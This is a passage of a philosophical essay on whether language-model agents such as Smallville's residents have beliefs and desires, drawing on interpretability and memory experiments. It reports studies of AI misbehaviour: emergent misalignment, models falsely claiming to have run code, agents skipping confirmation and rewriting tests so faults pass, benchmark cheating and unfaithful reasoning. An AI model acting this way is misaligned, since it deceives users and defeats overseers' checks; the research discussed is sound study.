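Chalmers takes the underlying problem from David Lewis, who asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. For a network, a researcher would start from its structure, weights, activations, history and, if necessary, surroundings. Any solution needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers says most such theories rely on *information* (what the state correlates with), on *use* (what it causes), or on both. Theories based on information work well for perception but badly for abstract concepts like democracy. Theories based on use handle those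 concepts better but often leave several interpretations open.

Hilary Putnam argued that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On a planet where a different liquid looked and behaved just like water, people in the same internal states as us would be thinking about that liquid, not about water. Suppose that two copies of Smallville run side by side and both produce the same prompt for Klaus. The activations will be identical, but each set concerns the party in its own town. So activations may be the vehicles of an agent's beliefs, but they can't by themselves determine which party the beliefs are about. Chalmers responds by either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or settling for the part of the content that doesn't depend on it, something like "the party I heard about is at five".

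Success would not prove that agents have minds. Chalmers works with a broader category of *generalised* propositional attitudes, and by this standard even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal. He thinks that disputes over which of several similar states should be called "belief" are at least partly verbal. This is a sensible way to get on with the research, but showing that Isabella has attitudes in this broad sense would not settle whether she wants a party as a person might, or only as a thermostat "wants" 70 degrees.

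### Representations yes, beliefs perhaps

Goldstein and Levinstein go through theories of representation, much as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did with theories of belief, and argue that language models do well on all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

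Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from Othello-GPT's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Causal theories of the kind Fodor held also require the state to affect behaviour. This requirement excludes cases where the activations only record the list of moves and the probe computes the board from them. When the experimenters edited the activations to change a square, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using those activations.

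According to structural theories, a representation has to mirror the relations among the things it represents, as a map does. Goldstein and Levinstein cite GPT-3, an older text-only model. After a prompt that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could match blue shades with their codes, so it must have had some grasp of how the colours relate. But structure alone doesn't determine what is represented, since activations for four, five and six o'clock might lie in order along a line, and so might activations for prices. They accept that structure has to be combined with something else. They also argue that training counts as a kind of selection, so teleosemantic theories can allow content in models too.

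The case is strongest for Othello-GPT, where the same states passed both the informational and the causal test, but this is also the example furthest from ordinary life. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so representing the board may not show much about how well a network grasps physical causes. In the version published in 2026, they add that Othello-GPT may pick its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They also say that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions they set to a small degree, though they think language models meet them far better.

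In both versions of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have robust internal representations, but that it remains open whether they have beliefs and desires. Nearly every theory ties beliefs and desires to dispositions to act, and a state can represent a game board without being part of any settled tendency to pursue something. In the 2024 version, they look for evidence of such tendencies in games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. An early ChatGPT model tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the player who receives them. Goldstein and Levinstein see signs of strategic thinking in this, but a sceptic could say that the model's behaviour merely depends on what came earlier in its prompt.

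### If the answer changes with the question

That sceptic can point out that a slight change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, as the philosopher and computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have observed. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious objection to beliefs and desires in language models. Suppose Klaus's model answers "five" when one resident asks when the party is, and "yes" when another asks whether it is at seven. Nothing about the party has changed, and neither question gave him evidence about the time. It is hard to say that he has one belief about the party, or to predict when he will turn up.

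One of Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies is that each session with a model produces a different agent. The agent in a chess session has the goal of winning and the agent in a poetry session has another goal, but each is internally consistent. This reply works for a chatbot but poorly for Smallville, where the scaffold calls the model separately for almost everything a resident does. If every call made a new agent, no single agent would have planned the party from start to finish. One could count all of Isabella's calls as one session because they share her notes, but then the stored text is what makes them a single agent.

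The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The changing answers would then be evidence of lying. This reply is at least testable, because a probe should classify "the party is at five" the same way whichever answer the model gives. Herrmann and Levinstein include this kind of stability in their coherence requirement, but the probes they examined didn't show it when the wording included negations. The probes may have been at fault rather than the models, so this doesn't refute the reply, but the reply has little evidence to support it so far.

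As a middle course, Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt either makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief, or is in a state like the one Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". People's opinions can also shift with the wording of a question, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. A lot depends on how often the model's verdict shifts and on which subjects. If Klaus's model wavers only when someone presses him with a leading question, it seems fair to say that he believes it's at five but is easily led.

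### Otto's notebook

Another problem with treating activations as beliefs is that they don't last. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, such as the belief you have while asleep that Paris is the capital of France. He says that in a network, activations encode occurrent attitudes and weights encode dispositional ones. That works for the belief about Paris, but the weights contain nothing about Isabella's party, and between calls there are no activations about it either. If Klaus believes all afternoon that the party is at five, only the file could hold that belief.

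Defenders of stored text can appeal to an example from "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, and that the belief was stored there, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

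Not every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind, so Clark and Chalmers set conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. The notebook is reliably available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can consult it easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds there.

A Smallville agent's file is certainly available, since the scaffold searches it all day, but a particular note is available only if it scores high enough to reach the prompt. An occasional miss doesn't matter, since Otto may sometimes skip a page of his notebook and Inga may sometimes forget. But the misses in Smallville can be systematic, because a note can matter without resembling the present situation. For example, if Klaus is deciding whether to start a long chapter in the library at half past four, the search may miss a note about a party at Hobbs Cafe because the party doesn't resemble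 anything about libraries or chapters.

Consulting a note is easier for the agent than for Otto. He has to take out his notebook and find the page, while the scaffold puts the note directly in the model's prompt. However, Otto can search his notebook if he senses that he has forgotten something, whereas a model in Smallville can't look for a note that the scaffold failed to supply.

Automatic endorsement depends on how the model responds to the notes it receives. It usually continues as if they were true, though nothing in the design forces it to. It should not endorse an old note that a new observation contradicts, just as Otto should not endorse his notebook's address for the museum if he arrives at 53rd Street and finds a car park.

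Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to also require that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past and that it is in the notebook for that reason. Most of a memory stream would fail this condition, because the server supplies the observations and the researchers wrote the opening description.

So the example supports the same limited version of the stored-text view that suits a dispositionalist, in which a note can be a belief between calls if the scaffold reliably retrieves it when it is relevant.

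The extended mind argument also still requires the network to represent things. Otto's notebook can extend his mind because he already has a mind. He understands English, wants to see the exhibition and can tell when he has reached 53rd Street. If nothing in the network represented anything, the file would have no mind to extend. The two views can then be combined, with standing beliefs in the file and active judgments in the activations. But only Otto reads his notebook, whereas the same model processes Klaus's notes in one call and Isabella's in the next, so it isn't obvious whose mind the notes extend.

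## The view that the agent is a character the model plays

One language model wrote the plans of all 25 residents of Smallville, but only Isabella's plans were about throwing a party. A natural explanation is that the model was playing the residents, much as a novelist writes the dialogue of every character. On this view, a language model can continue text in the manner of many kinds of people, and the prompt determines which kind. "Isabella wants to throw a party" describes a character, as "Hamlet wants revenge" does. Supporters of the view disagree about whether her desire is therefore fictional or whether the character is the only thing in the system that has desires.

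### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

The people who wrote a model's training text had beliefs and aims, but the model receives only their words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can still learn something about the writers' minds, because this helps it predict what they will write next. He makes two claims:

- While predicting text, current models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and of other agents it mentions.
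- These representations then shape what the model writes, as an agent's own mental states shape what the agent says.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. Each article has a single author, who believes a set of propositions A, a different set B, or everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 such short articles and trained a small network on them without labelling the authors. A classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for articles by believers in A, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

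The network as a whole had no consistent opinion, since one article it produced could contradict the next. Andreas concludes that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree, only the individual agents that the model represents in a particular context have beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary text. Let z stand for an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. An ideal predictor would consider every possible author and weight each one by how well it fits the text so far:

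P(next words | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next words | z, text)

A real network need not calculate this sum, but the formula shows why it helps to guess who wrote the text. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", most of the weight in the sum should go to people with unusual views about vegetables, and a good continuation depends on what else those people believe.

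A description in a prompt works by changing the weights P(z | text). Andreas cites an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model must have had some correct answers that it gave only when the supposed author would have given them. The whole increase can't be credited to the description of the professor, because that prompt also included examples of truthful answers to other questions.

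The summary at the top of an agent's prompt in Smallville serves the same purpose as the description of Professor Smith. The rest of the scaffold makes up for things that Andreas says models lack, such as a way to form long-term memories. He claims only that models have beliefs and goals, in some contexts, in the sense that a robot's planning or mapping software has them.

### Improvising a part

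A chatbot's conversation begins with a hidden prompt that resembles the opening of a play. The prompt introduces an assistant, perhaps gives some sample dialogue, and leaves the model to continue the script. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing what follows as role play. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and the chatbot says that France are the champions, they would say that it is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person as of 2018 who would believe this, not that the chatbot itself believes it.

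An actor usually knows the part in advance, but a chatbot improvises. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one. They think the model likewise starts with many possible characters rather than one, and narrows them down as the conversation continues. In the formula above, the weight stays spread over several values of z.

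Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot playing twenty questions could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. A language agent's notes do something similar. Isabella's file gives the time and place of her party, so the character has a settled plan whenever the scaffold retrieves that note. But where the file contains nothing relevant, there may be no fact about her to discover. Before her neighbours suggested a Shakespeare reading, repeated questions about English literature might have produced an enthusiast on one run and an indifferent cafe owner on the next. Shanahan and colleagues propose this kind of repetition to tell whether a false answer is invented or built into the weights, since only invented answers vary. Repetition would also show how much of an agent's character is settled at a given moment.

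Shanahan and colleagues firmly hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. However, they were discussing *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. They admit that preference fine-tuning, which commercial assistants also go through, may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

### The character that training selects

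In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the view to these trained assistants. They propose that a network learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Roughly, rewarding an answer gives more weight to the sorts of characters who would have given it.

The character view would explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common except that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for the same insecure code, since writing bad code on request is no sign of malice.

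Studies of activations also support this view. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful professionals. Pushing the activations the other way made models respond as if they were not AI systems. The same axis existed in the base models, so later training had not created it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control particular traits, and Marks and colleagues report that both prompts and training can shift these patterns.

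These results are good evidence that the Assistant's traits come from representations the network already used for people, but weaker evidence that the network contains nothing else with goals. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, warn that patterns reused from the original training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make their view look better supported than it is.

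The model that played Smallville's residents was already a trained assistant, so the residents may have been characters played by another character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues allow for such layers and point out that an actor with aims of its own may distort the part. Isabella's habit of accepting everyone's ideas for her party looks like such a distortion. On the character view, the Assistant's politeness carried over into a role it didn't suit.

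### Who wants the party

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where an assistant's goals come from, but do not settle on one. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is more like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own.

They also describe a possibility in between, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. For example, a network might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for that subject. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice isn't asked. But the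 user still gets a misleading answer, and studying either character's aims wouldn't explain why.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice to continue. In the message, the user promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads, and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. The text broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the trained model tended to favour the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model was usually close to even. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The network itself may have acquired preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as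 the Assistant would like. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained network only predicts text neutrally.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, not to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, any goals would belong to those entities. There is a good case for this, since one model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and a company can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. He calls the entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On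 and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out conscious experience, though that omission is serious only if desire requires experience.

In Smallville, a memory stream takes the place of the conversation, so Chalmers's proposal would make Isabella an entity tied to her memory file. It is still unsettled whether any mental states would belong to a running copy of a model, a thread or something else. Dung and Thormann (2026), who find that researchers use "roleplay" in many and possibly contradictory ways, take no position on this and refer readers to Chalmers and to work by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

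An interpretationist can choose among the candidates by asking which desires would make sense of everything each one does. The network wrote both Isabella's invitations and Rajiv's reasons for staying away, and the only goal that fits both is something like producing plausible text, which has nothing to do with parties. The scaffold's code is the same for every resident. But the goal of holding a party explains much of what Isabella's file, the scaffold and the model calls made on her behalf do together. An interpretationist should therefore credit the goal to this combined system.

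The combined system differs somewhat from the character it produces. Isabella, the character, has a body and a taste for coffee, which the system lacks. They can still share the goal of holding a party, because the system's outputs bring the party about.

### When the character can spend money

Colin Fraser, a data scientist quoted in *Large language models as actors* (2025), holds the sceptical version of this view and says that "Claude is not a real guy." He thinks the model is only writing its half of a fictional transcript, and that we are tempted to treat the character's principles and motives as the cause of what it says.

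The word "pretence" helps explain a human actor's behaviour because someone who plays a thief has aims of his own, such as earning his fee, which are why he takes the wallet on stage and returns it afterwards. It is less clear what the word adds for an agent that reliably books rooms, sends messages and spends money. Shanahan and colleagues say there are no other goals behind the character. If so, the network can't be pretending, because pretending requires a purpose. They offer role play as a metaphor, and they accept that once an agent can act through tools such as email, the distinction between playing a character that acts for itself and really acting for itself "starts to look a little moot". A user tricked into sending money to a real bank account loses it in either case.

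Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, avoids this difficulty by treating our interaction with chatbots as make-believe in which the people do the pretending. Make-believe can still convey facts. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, someone explains that a town is on the arch of the Italian boot. Italy isn't a boot, but the listener learns where the town is. "The agent wants to book a room" might likewise be literally false and still be a good guide to what the software will do.

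A fictionalist can accept every prediction made by treating the agent as wanting a room, and deny only that it literally wants one. An interpretationist would reply that if treating the agent this way predicts its behavior well enough, then it literally does want a room. The denial has more substance coming from a representationalist, who can say that the agent lacks the right inner state, or from someone who thinks that desire requires a capacity for pleasure.

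In some cases, pretence is still the right word. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro that it didn't have, and that a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Each model claimed or promised something that fit its character but that the system had not done or could not do. A booking agent would show the same fault if its payment tool failed and it still wrote "Your room is booked" because a good travel agent would say that at that point in the conversation. If it noticed the failure and tried another hotel, its behaviour would depend on whether it had actually booked a room, and pretence would explain much less of it.

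### One network, opposite goals

A model playing a friendly assistant will say it likes the user if asked. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* points out that the same model playing Darth Vader would threaten to destroy the user, and calls the two characters different masks of one model. If both characters' goals belonged to the network, it would have the conflicting goals of helping and destroying the user.

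People have conflicting desires too, but they have to choose between them. Someone who wants to finish a painting and go to a party on the same evening can't do both. The network that wrote for Isabella and Rajiv handled her party and his show in separate calls, with nothing carried over, so it never had to weigh one against the other. This is a good reason to say that the network can pursue either goal, given a suitable prompt, and that neither goal is its own.

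The argument works best for base models. A trained network can still play a villain, but some tendencies persist across its roles. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a set of instructions for making anthrax, with no sign of a conversation with an assistant, and the model changed the subject every time. A tendency that appears whatever the prompt is a much better candidate for a goal of the network itself, even if it began as a trait of the Assistant. By this standard, Isabella's plan for a party comes from her file, since another resident's file would have produced other plans, but her readiness to add a networking event to the party may well have come from the network.

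## Whether stored and written text steers what the agent does

If Isabella's plan for a party comes from her file, changing the file should change what she does. To test this, researchers can run an agent with a note m in its prompt, run it again from the same starting point with a different note m′, and compare how often it takes some action a:

effect = P(a | m) − P(a | m′)

The comparison takes many runs, because a model may act differently on the same prompt.

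A large effect shows that the note helps cause the action, but not that the note's meaning does. To show that the meaning matters, an experiment also needs two controls. A paraphrase of the note should leave the action about as likely as before, and a small edit to the note's meaning should change the action to match.

Suppose Klaus's prompt contains "The party is at five", and the action in question is leaving the library for Hobbs Cafe shortly before five. Each figure below is invented and gives the share of 100 runs in which he leaves.

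| Note in the prompt | Agent guided by meaning | Agent that reacts to any party | Agent that needs the exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The party is at five" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No note | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "The party starts at 5 p.m." | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| "The party is at seven" | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Deleting the note has the same large effect on all three agents, so deleting notes alone can't distinguish them. The reworded note identifies the agent that needs the exact words, and the note about seven o'clock identifies the one that goes to the cafe at five whenever it reads about a party. The drop from 0.90 to 0.88 could easily be chance, because with 100 runs of each kind the standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 0.04. A careful experimenter would also check that "seven" makes Klaus leave shortly before seven, since a note that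 merely confused him would also keep him in the library at five.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right that stored sentences are beliefs only if real agents resemble the one guided by meaning. Park and colleagues removed whole kinds of memory in the Smallville interviews, so those interviews correspond only to the row with no note.

### Lessons that made little difference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the memories of agents that improve by storing experience while their model's weights stay fixed. Some memories were step-by-step records of successful attempts, and others were short lessons drawn from past attempts, much like Reflexion's criticisms. The researchers measured how often the agents still succeeded, using four agent designs and nine sets of tasks, including ALFWorld's household games, errands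 on websites and factual questions.

One question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. A stored lesson for it was to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous. The researchers replaced such lessons with irrelevant ones ("Art expresses human creativity and emotion") or with strings of symbols, or left the space under the heading empty. They also emptied the step-by-step records, shuffled the steps, or swapped in records from unrelated tasks.

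Tampering with the records often lowered success sharply. A team of agents with a shared memory, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B, succeeded in 78.4% of the 134 ALFWorld games with its memory intact, but in 47.8% when the example records came from unrelated tasks. Replacing the lessons with symbols lowered success by only one game, to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records that the agents had collected themselves lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

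The lessons had little more influence in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant sentences or symbols worked about as well as keeping them, and sometimes slightly better. Having text under the right heading seems to have helped regardless of its content. This is a problem for the view that stored text is belief. People do come to believe general lessons like these from experience, but an agent that does equally well with a row of dollar signs hardly seems to believe them.

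But a lesson can help with some tasks and hurt with others, leaving the average success rate unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found cases of harm by looking for tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. In one, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. In its reasoning, the agent cited a stored lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed the lesson, answered from the visible total, and got it wrong. Without the lesson, it opened the order and answered correctly.

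Many of the lessons also contained nothing new to a capable model. A model hardly needs a note to check an exact name, but it can't state when Isabella's party starts unless the prompt includes the time. On questions that depend on general knowledge, even the step-by-step records made little difference. With its memory intact, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one test and 48 of 100 on another. After the various changes to its memory, it scored between 63 and 65 on the first and between 43 and 47 on the second, differences that could be due to chance.

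It is also doubtful that the records work as beliefs. A record of a successful attempt serves as a worked example, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting* had already traced ReAct's success to worked examples that closely resemble the task. Shuffled or irrelevant records could lower the model's success as faulty demonstrations would, by giving it something bad to copy, even if the model doesn't take them to be an account of its own past. The experiments did not test reworded records or lessons, so they don't show whether the effects would persist after paraphrasing.

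### Notes that agents applied too widely

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that agents' own notes can greatly change their behaviour. Each agent first did a small, harmless job, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. The scaffold then loaded the note into a fresh session, so the agent didn't have to search for it. The new task was simulated and had much higher stakes. It contained a problem that the agent would discover only if it looked, or one that it ought to raise with the user.

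Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. When the scaffold instead loaded the full transcript of the earlier session, the rates for the two models ranged from 10 to 60%. Short notes usually affected behavior more than the full transcript did, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found.

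The two findings are compatible. Zhao and colleagues mostly gave agents advice on how to do a task and measured whether they succeeded. Liang and colleagues gave agents a note about what a user wanted, which they could not have learned in training, and measured the action the note was about. Such notes are much more like "The party is at five", so Liang and colleagues' results are probably a better guide to Smallville.

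Another experiment provides some evidence that meaning matters. Users either asked for kindness after a painful event or complained that uncritical feedback had let their mistakes through. The notes the models then wrote pushed later judgments in opposite directions. After requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems in 55% of pairs when the user had supposedly written it, up from 21% without a note. After complaints about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Both kinds of note entered the prompt in the same way, so the mere presence of a note can't explain the difference. Each model wrote ten notes of each kind, so the effect didn't depend on a single wording. This evidence is still weaker than that from the two controls, because notes about kindness and notes about rigour differ in nearly all their wording.

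A written rule could influence an agent more than a transcript of the work it came from. In a third experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests over ten sessions and kept notes on how to do it, such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". In the next tasks, the test was right and the code was wrong. In one of them, a function kept certain records for 0 days instead of 3,650. Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault in 82% of episodes with its notes, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts of the repairs. This is about the best support that the stored-text view has, since the written rule itself seems to have given the agent its policy.

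It is harder to say what policy the sentence gave it. Liang and colleagues distinguish three sets of situations. For an earlier session H, a note m and an agent π:

- sc(H) contains the situations in which the user's request really applies.
- sc(m) contains the situations that the note's wording covers.
- sc_π(m) contains the situations in which the agent acts on the note.

Let c₀ be a routine clean-up, where acting without asking is fine. A note can keep this condition or lose it:

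m_full = (act, c₀)  m_gist = (act, any situation)

An agent that follows m_full exactly never acts harmfully. If it follows m_gist exactly, it acts without asking on every task, and its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀), the share of tasks that are not routine clean-ups. If one task in ten were a routine clean-up, the rate would be 0.9.

Many real notes lost the condition. In one, Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the instruction behind them. An agent that acts on such a note looks like someone with a false belief about what the user wants, because it wrote down the wrong thing and then acted on it consistently.

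Agents also went beyond what their memories said. A transcript contains exactly what the user said, so an agent that skips a safety check because of one has extended the request on its own. The judge's ratings of how broad a note was also did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. This reopens the question of translation for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who hold that a stored sentence means whatever fits its role in the agent. In an agent that applies it everywhere, "no need to confirm deletions" might then mean that there is no need to confirm anything. They could also say that the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning and the agent reasons badly from it, as people often do. The experiments don't settle which description is right, but on either one, reading the agent's file isn't enough to know what it will do.

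The effect of a note depends on the model as well. In one benchmark, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Notes about repairing tests raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on this benchmark from 29% to 74%, and Claude Fable 5's from 18% to 19%.

A scaffold can also run this sort of comparison itself. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that estimates whether each candidate memory improves the model's answer and selects only those with a positive and stable effect. Such a scaffold might retrieve an invitation that Smallville's search would miss, which would bring stored text closer to what a dispositionalist requires of a belief.

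### Saying one thing and doing another

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tests whether asking a model what it believes about people's behavior predicts how it acts when it plays those people. It uses an economic game about trust. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three models from 2024 how a trait such as age or education would affect the amount people send. Then they had the same models play 50 invented people and compared the stated effects with those in the game.

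They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of groups matches the order in the game and −1 if it is exactly reversed. When the models predicted the amounts in dollars, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 0 for the smaller one. All three models correctly predicted how openness to experience would matter, but their correlations for education were all negative. The measure is crude for some traits, such as citizenship, which has only two values and so can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

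The next experiment is closer to the test with m and m′. Mannekote and colleagues put a model's own stated beliefs into the prompt before it played, and then tried altered versions. The figures are correlations between the beliefs and the model's behaviour.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
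| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If the text were guiding the behaviour, the models should have followed the altered beliefs about as well as their own. The Llama models followed the text when it agreed with what they had already said, but mostly didn't when it disagreed. Gemma didn't follow it in either case. A new belief should be able to change what an agent does, so a sentence that the model follows only when it already leans that way is a poor candidate for a belief.

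The experiment is not quite a fair test, though, because the beliefs were about groups of people and each agent played one person. An old person can think that older people are generous and still keep the money. The beliefs were also the model's own predictions about its characters, and the characters need not have shared them. A further experiment avoided part of this problem by asking a model to forecast one character's moves against a partner who always returned the same amount. The forecasts mostly got worse over six rounds. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that newer models, which reason at length before they answer, may be more consistent.

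Models can also fail to act on a conclusion they have just written down. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) examines this "knowing-doing gap" in a game where the player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. The model scored each option, giving credit for good payouts so far and for having been tried few times, and was then supposed to choose the option with the highest score. Its written working identified the right option in 89% of cases, but the paper reports that the model failed to act on this knowledge when choosing. Representationalists might say that the model had the belief and something interfered with it. A dispositionalist would see little reason to attribute the belief at all, because the model didn't act on what it wrote.

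*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a simple maze. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. The researchers got these reports from separate calls, so the model may never have considered the wall in the call where it chose its move. The same behavior would puzzle us more in a person, because we expect one mind to both report the wall and choose the move.

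Repeating a text's words also does not show that the text guides an agent. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) gave groups of ten agents ethical instructions as bare rules, as rules with reasons, or as a description of a reflective character, and put the groups under social pressure. How much the agents repeated the instructions' vocabulary did not correlate significantly with how much they seemed to deliberate, apply principles consistently or treat each other as individuals. This is weak evidence, because Fukui describes these measures as exploratory and measured deliberation, for instance, by counting phrases such as "from her perspective".

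### Whether written reasoning leads to the action

If stored sentences are an agent's beliefs, the agent should use them in the reasoning it writes before it acts. Researchers have doubted this since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and Lanham and colleagues published *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers raised the same doubt about newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Zhao and colleagues describe the question in this line of research as whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decision or only justifies the decision afterwards. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which is roughly how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing.

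Written reasoning can leave things out and still cause the action. A man who takes a job for the money may list only its other attractions when he explains his choice, yet that list may have helped persuade him. Finding out whether the text is a cause requires changing it and seeing whether the action changes too.

Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one move to another in their maze, a 9 × 9 grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. They took the beginning of the reasoning behind one move and placed it after the prompt for a different move. Then they cut the reasoning off and forced the model to choose among left, right, up and down. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that position. The transplanted reasoning influenced the choice more than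 the correct map, which was still in the prompt.

The researchers could often change the model's move by adding a single sentence to its reasoning that said its second choice was correct. When the model gave less than a 0.7 probability to the move it would eventually have made, the added sentence changed its choice every time. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, the sentence changed the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence did so in only 9.6% of cases, so adding text alone does not explain the effect.

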